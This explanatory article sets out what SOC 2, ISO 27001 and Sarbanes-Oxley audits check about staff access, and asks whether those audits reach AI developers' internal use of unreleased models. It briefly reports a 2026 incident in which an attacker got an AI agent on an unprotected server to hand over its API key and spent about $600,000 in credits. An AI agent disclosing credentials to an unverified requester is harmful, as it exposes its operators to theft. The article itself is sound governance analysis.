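# What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and Sarbanes-Oxley audits check about staff access, and whether they could cover internal use of frontier AI models

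## What the three kinds of external audit say about staff access

Many companies pay outside auditors to examine how they control their staff's access to computer systems. A customer sending payroll files to a supplier wants to know that the supplier's employees cannot open them at will. An investor has a narrower concern, that someone inside a listed company could alter its accounts.

Companies buy three main products to answer these worries. A SOC 2 report gives a service company's customers a US accountant's opinion on the company's controls. With an ISO 27001 certificate, a certification body declares that a company's system for managing information security conforms to an international standard. In an audit under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's auditor gives investors an opinion on the controls behind its published accounts. The SOC 2 report and the section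 404 audit are both attestations, in which an independent practitioner measures a subject against stated criteria and gives a conclusion. None of the three products was designed with an AI developer's unreleased models in mind. Whether auditors could extend the same methods to cover how the developer's staff use those models depends first on what the methods achieve in ordinary companies.

### Three controls and one employee

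Suppose an engineer joins a company that runs payroll for other businesses. Her manager requests the access she needs, and the IT team grants it. She can change the program code but cannot open any client's payroll. Two years later she moves to the team that keeps the servers running and receives administrator rights. Nobody removes her old rights, because nobody has a reason to think of them. She can now write code and install it on the live system, and companies generally try not to let one person do both.

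An access review, or recertification, is meant to catch this. A responsible person, often the line manager or the system's owner, periodically goes through the list of users and confirms or removes each one's rights. The interval varies. The State of Nevada's *Access Controls and Auditing*, a rule for state systems, requires system managers to re-evaluate every user's access quarterly, with a further review when someone leaves or is reassigned. Berkeley Lab (2015), a US national laboratory, set its intervals by risk, with reviews every six months for system administrators and other very sensitive roles and every twelve months for roles it considered sensitive.

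The engineer's administrator rights are privileged access, meaning rights to administer a system, change its settings or get past its normal restrictions. A payroll clerk sees the records that the application displays, but an administrator may also be able to read the underlying database, create new accounts, or switch off the recording of her own actions. Because the access review establishes only what she could do, companies add log review, in which people or software examine recorded activity for signs of error or misuse.

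When she leaves, the company should disable her accounts. Under one university's *Standards for Granting and Removing IT Access*, a retiring employee permanently loses every role except self-service, but after an administrative review, someone on leave may keep access for up to three months. If the IT team overlooks an account, the next access review may find it, and log review may detect any use of it in the meantime. This overlap matters when an auditor decides how serious a single failure was.

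### Design, operation and reasonable assurance

Auditors distinguish between deficiencies in a control's design and deficiencies in its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, gives the clearest definitions in *AS 2201*, its standard for Sarbanes-Oxley 404 audits. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if everyone followed it. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not run as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly.

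At the payroll company, an access review that leaves out contractors has a design fault, even if managers carry it out faithfully. If the list is complete but managers approve it without reading it, or skip a quarter, the fault is in operation. The PCAOB ordinarily accepts a walkthrough as enough to check design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a case through the process while asking questions, watching the work and reading documents. Checking operation usually takes more work, because a good written policy doesn't prove that anyone followed it in a given month.

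In both SOC 2 reports and 404 audits, the auditor offers reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), which represents US public company auditors, described this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". A control can therefore fail occasionally and still count as effective, as the PCAOB explicitly accepts. The PCAOB also lists ways around internal control that no audit can rule out, including collusion and improper override by management. This limit probably matters more for staff access than for most subjects, because the people whom access controls most need to stop include two administrators acting together and an executive who tells the IT team to make an exception.

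### The SOC 2 report

Accountants call the payroll company a service organisation. Its clients cannot all inspect its servers, so it pays a certified public accountant (CPA) to examine its controls and shows them the report. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Department of Labor's website, auditors restrict the use of a SOC 2 report to the company itself and to current or prospective customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about the system to understand the report.

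The auditor measures the controls against the trust services criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) allow a report on one or more of the five categories in the title, and the criteria on access to systems apply to all five. One of the access criteria, CC6.3, applies directly to the engineer. Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules* reproduces this criterion, under which the company authorises, modifies and removes access according to people's roles, taking into account least privilege (no more rights than the job needs) and segregation of duties (no one person has a risky combination of duties).

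The periodic access review appears in a "point of focus", which is guidance on how to meet that criterion. The AICPA states that using the criteria does not require an assessment of whether the company has addressed each point of focus, and management may replace those that do not suit its circumstances. A company could therefore in principle receive a favourable opinion without running periodic access reviews, if its other controls satisfied the criterion. Anyone who wants to know whether a company runs them has to check the controls listed in the report. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that the revised points of focus on access cover employees, contractors, vendors, business partners and the accounts that software uses.

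The criteria also leave much for the company to define. Many of them end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 engagement, AICPA guidance ties those objectives to management's commitments to customers and the requirements for the system. The auditor therefore uses a common set of criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would meet its own commitments and requirements.

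There are two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on management's description of the system and on the design of the controls as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a stated period, and lists the tests and their results. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), an explainer by a practising SOC 2 auditor, describes this extra check as whether controls "operate the way you say they operate over time". The payroll company's clients could learn from a Type 1 report that the company had a sensible procedure for leavers on 30 June, but not whether anyone had used it.

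A Type 2 report can show problems in two places that readers easily confuse, the auditor's opinion and the table of exceptions. CertPro's *SOC 2 Report* says such a report typically runs to between 50 and 150 pages, with the opinion in Section 1 and the exceptions in Section 4. An exception, which some auditors call a deviation, is a tested instance in which a control did not operate as described. For example, if company policy was to close the engineer's account within one day of her leaving and it stayed open for nine, the auditor lists an exception. The auditor then weighs it with everything else, such as whether she had already handed back the only laptop from which the account worked, and may still give a clean, or "unqualified", opinion.

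A qualified opinion is a conclusion about the subject as a whole. For audits of accounts, PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines it as a conclusion that the statements present the company's position fairly "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that they do not present it fairly. Attestations use the same types of opinion. Varsity Tutors' *Attestation Reporting*, an exam-preparation explanation, says that a material problem usually leads to a qualified opinion if it is confined to one area and to an adverse opinion if it is pervasive. An auditor who cannot get the evidence may decline to give any opinion, and the AICPA's SOC 2 guide includes a model report for that case, the *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* with a disclaimer. If the payroll company had stopped closing leavers' accounts for half the year, and nothing else had caught the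 omission, its clients should expect at least a qualified opinion. A single late closure would more likely appear only as a line in the table in Section 4, so that section is worth reading even when the opinion is clean.

Companies often say that they are "SOC 2 certified", but accountants object to the term. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, described SOC 2 as an examination that offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements and that only a licensed CPA may sign. Pawlicki opposes badges because one engagement may cover a single category and another all five, in businesses of very different complexity, and a common badge would imply that these companies had all done the same thing. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten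 SOC credibility*, SOC 2 examiners never use the word "compliance" either, although many people selling SOC 2 work do.

The objection is substantive, though the AICPA also has a profession to protect. A certificate implies a pass mark, which a SOC 2 report doesn't have. A company still has a SOC 2 report if its auditor qualified the opinion or gave an adverse one. A customer who hears that a supplier "has SOC 2" therefore learns very little until they read the opinion and see which system it covers.

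A shorter version for the general public, the SOC 3 report, includes the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results. Verisign, which helps run the internet's domain name system, published a *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC3) Report* for 2017. It covers the system Verisign uses in signing the root zone, the top level of the domain name system.

### The ISO 27001 certificate

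ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal checks an organisation uses to decide how to protect information and to keep those protections working. The current edition dates from 2022. An annex lists 93 controls, according to soc2auditors' *ISO 27001*, including reviewing access rights, restricting privileged access, and logging. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its choices and reasons in a statement of applicability.

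The organisation also chooses and pays the certification body. One such firm, DNV, describes itself on its sales page, *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*, as an accredited third party, meaning that another body has checked its competence. Another certifier, ERM CVS, says in *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification Information Security Management System (ISMS)* that it confirms the scope, reviews readiness in Stage 1, and evaluates the annex controls in detail in Stage 2. The readers are mostly customers and others doing due diligence on a supplier, much as with SOC 2, and they receive a finding of conformity without an account of each test.

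In an ISO 27001 audit, a failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. The organisation must fix any major nonconformity before it can receive the certificate, according to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For a minor one, the auditor asks for a correction plan and checks at the next annual surveillance audit that the organisation has carried it out, according to a second Cloud Security Alliance guide. The certificate lasts three years. If the auditor found the engineer's forgotten account, it would probably count as a minor nonconformity. A company that had promised access reviews in its own policy and never held one might face a major one.

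Either way, an outsider would be unlikely to hear of it. A certificate cannot be qualified, so a customer who sees a valid one cannot tell whether the company has no findings or is still working through several.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley 404 audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposed rule from the US securities regulator, summarises section 404. Under 404(a), management assesses the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes meant to keep its published accounts reliable, as of the end of each financial year. Under 404(b), the company's financial auditor must also attest to that assessment. The company pays for this too, but the auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board, and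 anyone can read it in the annual report.

The auditor assesses controls against the same recognised framework that management uses, typically the one from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies. The audit covers staff access as part of IT general controls, which are the controls over access, changes and operations that financial systems depend on. It considers staff access only where a failure could affect the accounts. The engineer's leftover rights matter to this auditor if they give access to the ledger or a system that feeds it.

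The auditor gives a single opinion on whether ICFR was effective "in all material respects" on the last day of the year. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent, or detect in time, a material misstatement. If even one exists on that date, PCAOB rules require the auditor to identify it and give an adverse opinion rather than a milder, qualified one.

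The auditor does not tell investors about deficiencies below that threshold. It does not have to search for them, and it privately reports any it finds to management and the more important ones to the audit committee as well. A company can therefore receive a clean 404 opinion even if a fair number of its access reviews were done badly.

Many listed companies have no auditor's opinion on their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). In 2024, 51.9 percent of reporting companies were smaller filers exempt from Section 404(b), according to the SEC, and some newly listed companies are also exempt. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the requirement only for companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $2 billion, about 19 percent of the total, and only once they have been filing reports for five years. Under that rule, an AI developer of any size could list its shares and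 go five years without an auditor's opinion on its ICFR, though management would still have to make its own assessment.

The table compares the three products on the points that most affect what a reader can take from them.

| | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | Sarbanes-Oxley 404 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Trust services criteria, in one to five categories | ISO/IEC 27001, with the annex controls that the company applies | A recognised control framework, typically COSO's |
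| Period covered | Type 1: one date. Type 2: a stated period | Three years' validity, with annual surveillance audits | The last day of the financial year |
| Who sets scope | The company | The company; the certification body confirms it | The auditor, following the risk of material misstatement in the accounts |
| What the public can see | Nothing, unless the company also publishes a SOC 3 report | That a valid certificate exists, and for what scope | The full opinion, including any material weakness |

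## Finding which systems the company put in scope

An auditor's opinion covers only the system the company chose to have examined, so a reader should identify that system before looking at any results. In a SOC 2 report, it is in the system description, usually Section 3, which management writes. The auditor does not tell the company to add another system just because outsiders want to know about it.

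Few full SOC 2 reports are public. One is the *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has put on its website. METR has only about 30 staff, but the report is unusually relevant because they handle other companies' unreleased models.

### Reading a SOC 2 system description

METR staff run tests on AI models with a system called the "Production Inspect Action Platform". The scope includes the machines that run the tests, the stored results, and a service called Middleman that passes requests to the models. It excludes "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts" and anything that supports the service only indirectly. A reader would have to ask METR which systems that last exclusion covers.

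An incident in March 2026 shows why the auditor's opinion shouldn't be taken as a judgment of METR's security in general. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. According to METR (2026), a fault in the researcher's app switched the login off without any warning. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used it to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. The server was almost certainly outside the boundary of the 2025 report, so the theft doesn't contradict the auditor's opinion.

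The service commitments come after the boundary, and are the promises that the auditor measures the controls against. METR's commitments include keeping users away from information that their role does not require. EY notes that, under the AICPA's revised guidance, companies should describe their main commitments in enough detail for a reader to understand them, and that referring to a description published elsewhere is often not enough. The detail matters because commitments can be narrow. If the payroll company has promised to protect clients' files but has made no promise about its own program code, its report may contain little about who can copy the code.

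The company also picks the categories. METR chose security alone, which matters little for staff access because the access criteria apply in every category. A more serious gap is that none of the five categories is specific to AI, and no criterion deals with who may use a model before its release or whether the company keeps a record of what they asked it. The general criteria on access and monitoring can reach those subjects, but only if the company has put the relevant system in scope. (A company can also ask for an examination against added criteria.)

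Suppliers are often left out of scope too. METR rents its computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its auditor did not examine AWS's controls, an arrangement accountants call a carve-out. In its opinion on METR, the auditor assumes that AWS guards its data centres and destroys old hardware properly, and METR reads AWS's SOC 2 report once a year to check. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* advises customers to get the supplier's report as well if the supplier's work affects them. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the auditor tests the supplier's relevant controls along with the company's. A carve-out matters most for staff access when the supplier's employees could open the data.

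Customers are responsible for some controls. The payroll company might assume that each client will tell it within a day when a payroll clerk leaves. If the client forgets, the clerk's login keeps working, even though the payroll company has done nothing wrong. Deloitte says that SOC reports list these customer controls but the auditor does not test them. It adds that the service company's controls may not be enough without them. METR's report is simpler because METR says its commitments don't depend on any controls by its users.

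Two companies with identical system boundaries can both receive clean reports while using different controls. Under CC6.3, the criterion on granting and removing access, METR lists a quarterly access review, a written policy on adding and removing users, a checklist for leavers, and access based on job role. Another company might have no quarterly review and instead grant administrator rights that expire automatically after a few hours. Because the points of focus are guidance, both could satisfy the criterion. A customer worried about access that nobody remembered to remove might reasonably prefer the second company.

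### Reading an ISO 27001 certificate

An ISO 27001 certificate has a scope statement, often a sentence or two with a list of sites. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2024), the certification arm of the accounting firm EY, issued Google a certificate, now expired, that lists more than a hundred data centres and more than a hundred offices. The offices include London, where Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, has its headquarters. Listing London doesn't put the researchers' systems in scope, because EY CertifyPoint limited the certificate to "Enterprise Customers" and to "selected production infrastructure".

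The certificate also refers to a Google manual of July 2023, which restricts the scope further, and to the statement of applicability of August 2023, under which all 93 controls in the standard's annex apply. A reader therefore cannot determine the exact scope from the certificate alone. Google holds other certificates too, so knowing that it is ISO 27001 certified is not enough to identify which parts of the company are covered. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2025) covers its advertising business and has a separate statement of applicability.

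The organisation bases its statement of applicability on a risk assessment. Under clause 6.1.2 of the standard, it identifies and ranks the risks to information within its chosen scope. Under clause 6.1.3, it decides how to treat each risk and which controls that requires, then compares those controls with the annex to check for any it has missed. The statement lists the controls the organisation needs, why it needs them and whether it has implemented them, and explains why it left out any control in the annex. The people responsible for each risk approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

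A company that writes all its own software can exclude the control on outsourced development with one line saying that it outsources none. The payroll company would struggle to exclude the control on access rights, because its employees can open clients' records every working day.

ISO/IEC 27006, the standard for certification bodies, requires them to confirm that the risk assessment covers all of the certified scope, and that the controls, the statement of applicability and the results of the risk assessment are consistent. An auditor should therefore object if the payroll company excludes access reviews while its risk assessment ranks leftover access as a serious danger. If the company had ranked that danger as trivial, the auditor could question the method and evidence behind the ranking, but the company decides how much risk to accept.

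A system left out of scope is harder to spot than an excluded control. The organisation never assesses that system's risks for the certificate, so it has no exclusion to justify, and its statement of applicability can still include all 93 controls.

### What the leading AI developers publish about scope

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not name any research cluster, unreleased model or internal staff tool as in scope on the public pages where they describe their audits. They differ a good deal in how much they disclose.

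OpenAI gives the clearest account. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has a grid that shows which of eight business products are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards, and a separate grid for two government products. The business products include the API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex. A blank cell means "not in scope or not applicable", but research systems have no row, so the grid doesn't show whether they are in scope. Codex is the hardest entry to interpret because OpenAI's own engineers use it too, and an outsider can't tell from the grid whether their use, perhaps with models that customers do not have, runs through the service that the auditor examined.

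OpenAI's *Trust Portal* adds that the latest SOC 2 report runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Customers with an account can read it. The ISO 27001 certificate is for "OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services", and the portal also lists a statement of applicability.

Google publishes the longest list, with well over a hundred services (Google Cloud, 2026), including Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and the Gemini app. The closest entry to staff access is probably Access Transparency, which gives customers logs of what Google's staff did with their content. It is a control over customers' data and would not record a Google researcher trying out a new model. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* says the shorter SOC 3 report has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report, so a reader who only wants to know which systems are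 in scope can start with the SOC 3 report. Google describes that report as public but asks customers to request it through a portal.

Anthropic is less specific. It lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II and ISO 27001 on a help page about "commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API", and invites readers to request copies. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* (2026), a certificate from TX-RAMP, Texas's programme for approving cloud services, places the API in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". The word "production" suggests that research systems are out of scope, but only the system description could confirm this.

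xAI discloses least. xAI's *Security* (2026) states that the company is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and sends customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to its trust centre for more. It does not name the system that the auditor examined. A public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), covers the grok.com website, but the document behind it is a questionnaire about security controls, with yes-or-no answers, and not an auditor's report.

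Because of these confidentiality terms, the public can't find out exactly which systems the SOC 2 report covers at any of the four. A customer could learn more by signing an agreement and reading the system description, but might then not be allowed to tell anyone else what it contains.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for how an organisation manages AI. The broadest descriptions of scope appear here. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models". An unreleased model might not count as one of those until it becomes a product. Anthropic (2025), announcing a certificate issued by the certification body Schellman, mentions policies for designing and developing AI systems as well as deploying them. But Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not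 mandate specific AI controls". Even a certificate that clearly covered unreleased models would not, on its own, show that anybody had reviewed which employees could use them.

### Reading an API report for something else

Suppose a government department buys access to an AI developer's API. The department has heard that the developer's staff are already using a much stronger model, and it wants to know whether the developer restricts and records that use. The developer sends its SOC 2 Type 2 report, which has a clean opinion and no exceptions.

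The department first reads the system description, which defines the system as the production API. The description does not mention the research cluster, where staff use separate accounts to reach the new model. The commitments do not help either. The developer has promised to keep customers' prompts confidential, but an employee who sets the new model to search for software flaws overnight does not break that promise.

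The auditor tested the access reviews and found that managers had checked every user of the in-scope components each quarter. Suppose 40 engineers can administer the API, which is in scope, and 600 researchers can use the new model, which is not. The reviews would cover only the 40 engineers. If any of the researchers were also among the 40, managers would have checked only their rights over the API.

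If one sign-on system controls both the API and the cluster, the auditor's tests of how quickly departing staff lose their accounts are also some evidence about the cluster. The department should ask the developer which routes staff, and agents acting for them, can use to reach the unreleased model, and which of the tested controls apply to each route. If none apply, the report is no evidence of whether controls on staff use are strong or weak.

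SOC 2 does not require this result. METR's staff use other companies' unreleased models, and METR put the platform they use inside the system boundary. The system description includes role-based access to "different model tiers" and audit logging, and METR classes even the existence of a prerelease model as sensitive. An auditor applied the ordinary security criteria to all this, but examined only the design of the controls, on one date. An AI developer could likewise name its internal model platform as the system, though the boundary would be harder to draw because the developer has far more staff and more ways to reach a model.

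### Should the company choose?

The best reason to let the company choose is that companies face different risks. METR has no data centre of its own, while Google has more than a hundred, so a single list of required systems and controls would suit neither. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) says "Security is not one-size-fits-all", meaning that a control that is adequate at one company may be insufficient at another. Letting the company choose also keeps the audit affordable. Customers mostly want to know about the service they buy, and an auditor with a fixed budget can test one service more thoroughly than a whole company.

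However, the company has an incentive to leave out untidy systems, and research systems tend to be untidy because researchers change them constantly. Intruders and careless employees aren't limited to the systems in scope, as METR found. The sales page usually shows the audit badge without listing the systems it covers. KPMG itself tells readers to check that a report covers the systems, services and locations they rely on.

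The arrangement seems defensible for customers, who can read the description and refuse to buy until the company widens the scope. It works much less well for internal use of AI models, because the people that use might harm are mostly not customers and don't have that leverage. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor, by contrast, examines whichever systems pose a risk to the accounts. Developers could easily fix part of the problem by publishing what they left out, as METR did in a single clause. OpenAI would only need to add a row for research systems to its grid, even if every cell were blank.

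## Deciding whether Sarbanes-Oxley testing reaches a system

The auditor finds the systems that matter in a section 404 audit by starting from the published accounts and working down to the software they depend on, following the steps in the PCAOB's AS 2201. An outsider who knows roughly how the business earns and spends money can follow the same steps and make a fair guess at whether the audit reached a given system.

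### From the accounts down to the login

The PCAOB calls this a top-down approach in paragraph .21 of the standard. The auditor first considers the financial statements as a whole and the company-wide controls, then turns to particular accounts. Suppose an AI developer charges its API customers by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. For that revenue, the auditor would follow six steps.

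1. The auditor decides whether API revenue is a significant account, meaning one that could reasonably contain a misstatement large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole. Size counts, and so do complexity, the volume of transactions and exposure to fraud.
2. The auditor picks the relevant assertions. An assertion is a claim that a figure in the accounts implies, and the PCAOB lists five kinds: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Completeness is relevant here, because the company cannot bill for tokens that it failed to count.
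3. The auditor looks for likely sources of misstatement by asking "what could go wrong?", often during a walkthrough from the customer's request to the ledger. An engineer might, for example, change the counting code so that it drops every request above a certain length.
4. The auditor identifies a control that would catch this. Every day, the company might compare the tokens its servers processed with the tokens it billed. Under paragraph .39, the auditor tests the controls that are important to the conclusion on each relevant assertion, and can usually skip any that duplicate them.
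5. The auditor identifies the applications that the control depends on, in this case the billing software that makes the comparison and the metering system that supplies the counts.
6. The auditor tests the IT general controls over those applications. If any engineer could alter the comparison unnoticed, it would prove little, so the auditor checks who has access and who approves changes.

The auditor considers access reviews only at the last step. In paragraph .36, the PCAOB says that identifying IT risks "is not a separate evaluation" but part of the top-down approach, so the auditor has no separate duty to find out who can log in to what. Under paragraph .11, the auditor need not test a control if its failure would not create a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

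A company can take a system out of scope by changing where the figures come from, but not by showing that it runs the system well, because the auditor judges whether an account is significant without considering the controls over it.

Under paragraph .62, auditors must evaluate the severity of every control deficiency that comes to their attention, including those they were not looking for. Suppose an auditor testing billing notices that a researcher who left in March can still open an unreleased model. The auditor should ask whether the same lapse left anyone with access to billing. If it didn't, and the model is not connected to the accounts, the lapse is not a deficiency for this audit, because the PCAOB defines a deficiency by whether the company can prevent or detect misstatements.

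Whether testing reaches a system depends heavily on how large an error must be to count as material. The PCAOB sets no percentage in AS 2201, but auditors often start from a small share of revenue or profit. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported half-year revenue of $16.3 billion. At that rate, an illustrative threshold of 0.5% of annual revenue would be about $160 million. The $600,000 of model credits that an attacker used up at METR would be less than 0.5% of that threshold. However, the PCAOB treats any fraud by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness, regardless of the amount.

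### Four systems of an AI developer

The table shows where the steps lead for four systems that an AI developer might run.

| System | Account and assertion | What could go wrong | Does the 404 audit reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ledger | Every significant account, all assertions | Someone posts or alters an entry without approval | Yes |
| Usage-based billing | Revenue: completeness, occurrence, valuation | The system miscounts tokens or applies the wrong price | Yes, if usage determines a material part of revenue |
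| Cluster scheduler | Cost of revenue and research expense: allocation, presentation | Jobs carry the wrong label, so their cost lands on the wrong line | Only if the company uses its records to split costs |
| Staff interface to an unreleased model | Usually none | A researcher uses the model for a forbidden purpose, but the accounts stay correct | Usually not |

Sarbanes-Oxley testing covers the general ledger unless it belongs to a subsidiary too small to matter. If an outside supplier hosts the ledger, the auditor still has to cover it, often with the help of a SOC 1 report, which is an attestation on the supplier's controls that affect its customers' accounts.

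Billing is nearly as clear a case for a developer that charges by use. Anthropic's job advert *Accounting, Revenue Internal Controls* describes a "metering pipeline that feeds billing and revenue recognition", and the person hired will set the checks that confirm metering, billing and the ledger agree. If a developer sold only flat monthly subscriptions, metering would just enforce usage limits, and the auditor would look at the number of subscribers instead.

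An audit of billing might also touch on staff use of models. A developer may meter its staff's requests with the same system as customers' requests, using a marker that stops the system from billing staff. An engineer who put that marker on a customer's account would make the customer's usage free, so an auditor has reason to test who can apply it. The test would help show that every marked account belonged to staff, but not what the staff had asked the model to do.

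The cluster scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on which chips. Its records affect the accounts when the company uses them to divide the computing bill between cost of revenue (serving customers) and operating expenses (including research). Anthropic has advertised for someone to write policies on how to divide infrastructure costs between the two. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing and splits the bill by the label on each job. If $1 billion of work for customers is labeled as research, the developer reports a gross profit $1 billion too high, although its overall profit or loss is correct. Investors watch gross profit closely, so the auditor would want to know who can set or edit the labels.

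This brings the scheduler's access controls into the audit, but only because they protect the accuracy of the labels. A researcher who runs an unreleased model all night to search for software flaws, and labels the job accurately as research, causes no error in the accounts. The scheduler would drop out of scope if the developer rented separate clusters for research and for customers and used the invoices to split the cost.

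Sarbanes-Oxley testing normally excludes the staff interface at the first step, because no significant account depends on it. That would change if the developer began charging a customer for early access through the interface, or used the interface's records instead of the scheduler's to divide up costs.

AI agents make the boundary less clear. If an engineer tells an agent running on the unreleased model to rewrite part of the billing code, the auditor has reason to ask what rights the agent has in the billing system and who approved the change. But the auditor can answer both questions by examining the billing system, without examining the interface or anything else the agent did. Anthropic seems to expect such cases. Another job advert, Anthropic's *Lead, Security Controls Assurance*, lists duties that include reviewing "agent framework changes" for their effect on Sarbanes-Oxley controls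 before engineers build them.

The advert names home-built financial systems, usage-based billing and revenue metering as useful experience, which is roughly what the steps above would predict. An advert is weak evidence of scope, and the auditor makes its own decision. Anthropic also wants controls that overlap with SOC 2 and the ISO standards to be "designed once and evidenced once". A shared sign-on control that the 404 auditor tests could therefore protect research systems too.

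### Whether weights and computing power count as assets

The staff interface arguably belongs in scope after all. In definition A5, the PCAOB includes in ICFR the policies that give reasonable assurance of preventing or promptly detecting "unauthorized acquisition, use, or disposition of the company's assets". Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are arguably an AI developer's most valuable asset. Computing power is also worth a great deal. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing revealed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. An employee who runs an unreleased model for a forbidden purpose appears to be using both the weights and the computing power without authority.

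However, the definition reaches only unauthorised use "that could have a material effect on the financial statements". Theft of model weights would mostly fall outside it. US accounting rules generally require a company to treat research and development as an expense when it incurs the cost, so weights that a developer trained itself may have little or no value on its balance sheet, and the developer would have little to write down if someone copied them. It might lose customers afterwards, but its accounts would report the lower revenue correctly. Weights acquired by buying another company could be different, because the buyer generally records acquired technology as an asset, and a theft might force it to reduce the recorded value.

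Computing power appears in the accounts as an expense or a lease. But a developer that has rented chips owes the same rent whatever its staff run on them, so misuse would usually, at most, put some of the cost on the wrong line. For that error to reach the illustrative threshold of $160 million, at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, an employee would have to take over about 6,000 chips for a whole year. An employee trying to do harm with a very capable model might need it for only one evening, so the misuse could fall far below the threshold.

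A defender of the argument could reply that the PCAOB wrote "effect" in A5, not "misstatement". If thieves cost a company $1 billion and it records the loss properly, the accounts are right, but the theft has still affected them. This is a fair reading of A5, but the rest of the standard gives it less support. In paragraph .34, the PCAOB's list of what the auditor should identify refers to unauthorised use that could result in "a material misstatement of the financial statements", and the PCAOB also defines a material weakness by misstatement. On those terms, a shop that loses stock to thieves every week can still have effective ICFR if it counts its stock reliably and writes off what is missing.

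The argument therefore seems to work only in unusual cases, such as when misuse of a model leads to a lawsuit so large that the developer has to disclose it or set money aside. Even then, the auditor would mainly test how the company identifies and records legal claims, and would have little reason to test who had been using the model.

### The separate law on internal accounting controls

Lawyers have had a similar dispute over section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which is easy to confuse with section 404. Congress added it in 1977, and it requires companies that report to the SEC to maintain "internal accounting controls". Among other things, these must give reasonable assurance that people have access to assets only with management's authorisation. That clause has no materiality limit like the one in A5. The SEC enforces this duty itself, separately from the assessment and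 audit under section 404.

The SEC read "assets" broadly in June 2024, when it settled a case with R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company that attackers had breached in late 2021. It treated the company's computer systems and networks as assets, and found that the company's controls had not given reasonable assurance that only authorised people could access them. R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million without admitting or denying the findings. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that computers may process transactions in a company's assets but are not the kind of asset this law covers.

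Under the SEC's interpretation, an AI developer's clusters would count as assets, and its weights very probably would too. But the law would only require the developer to enforce its own management's decisions about access. If management allowed every researcher to use a new model for any purpose, all of that use would be authorised.

A month after the settlement, a federal judge rejected the broad reading. The SEC had sued SolarWinds, a software company, in October 2023 over its statements and controls before and after a 2020 attack, in which intruders put malicious code into an update of its Orion product. According to Tannenbaum and Rudawski's *SolarWinds Dismissed*, this was the first case in which the SEC based an accounting controls claim on technical security failings. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed that claim on 18 July 2024, holding that internal accounting controls concern the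 integrity of a company's financial transactions, not security weaknesses in source code or networks.

The judge let through only the claims about SolarWinds' public "Security Statement", which described its access controls and password policies. The judge found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the company's practice differed materially from this description. But in 2025 the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had granted access by role and enforced complex passwords during the relevant period. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again.

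The dismissal did not settle what "assets" means. The trial judge had already rejected the accounting controls claim, no appeal court ruled on it, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Tannenbaum and Rudawski warn that the SEC's priorities could swing back under another administration. But the SEC would have to overcome a detailed ruling against it, and winning would not change how auditors set the scope of a 404 audit. The part of the case that survived longest may be more useful to people worried about internal use of AI models, because investors and regulators have a more conventional complaint if a listed developer publishes a materially false description of how it restricts its staff.

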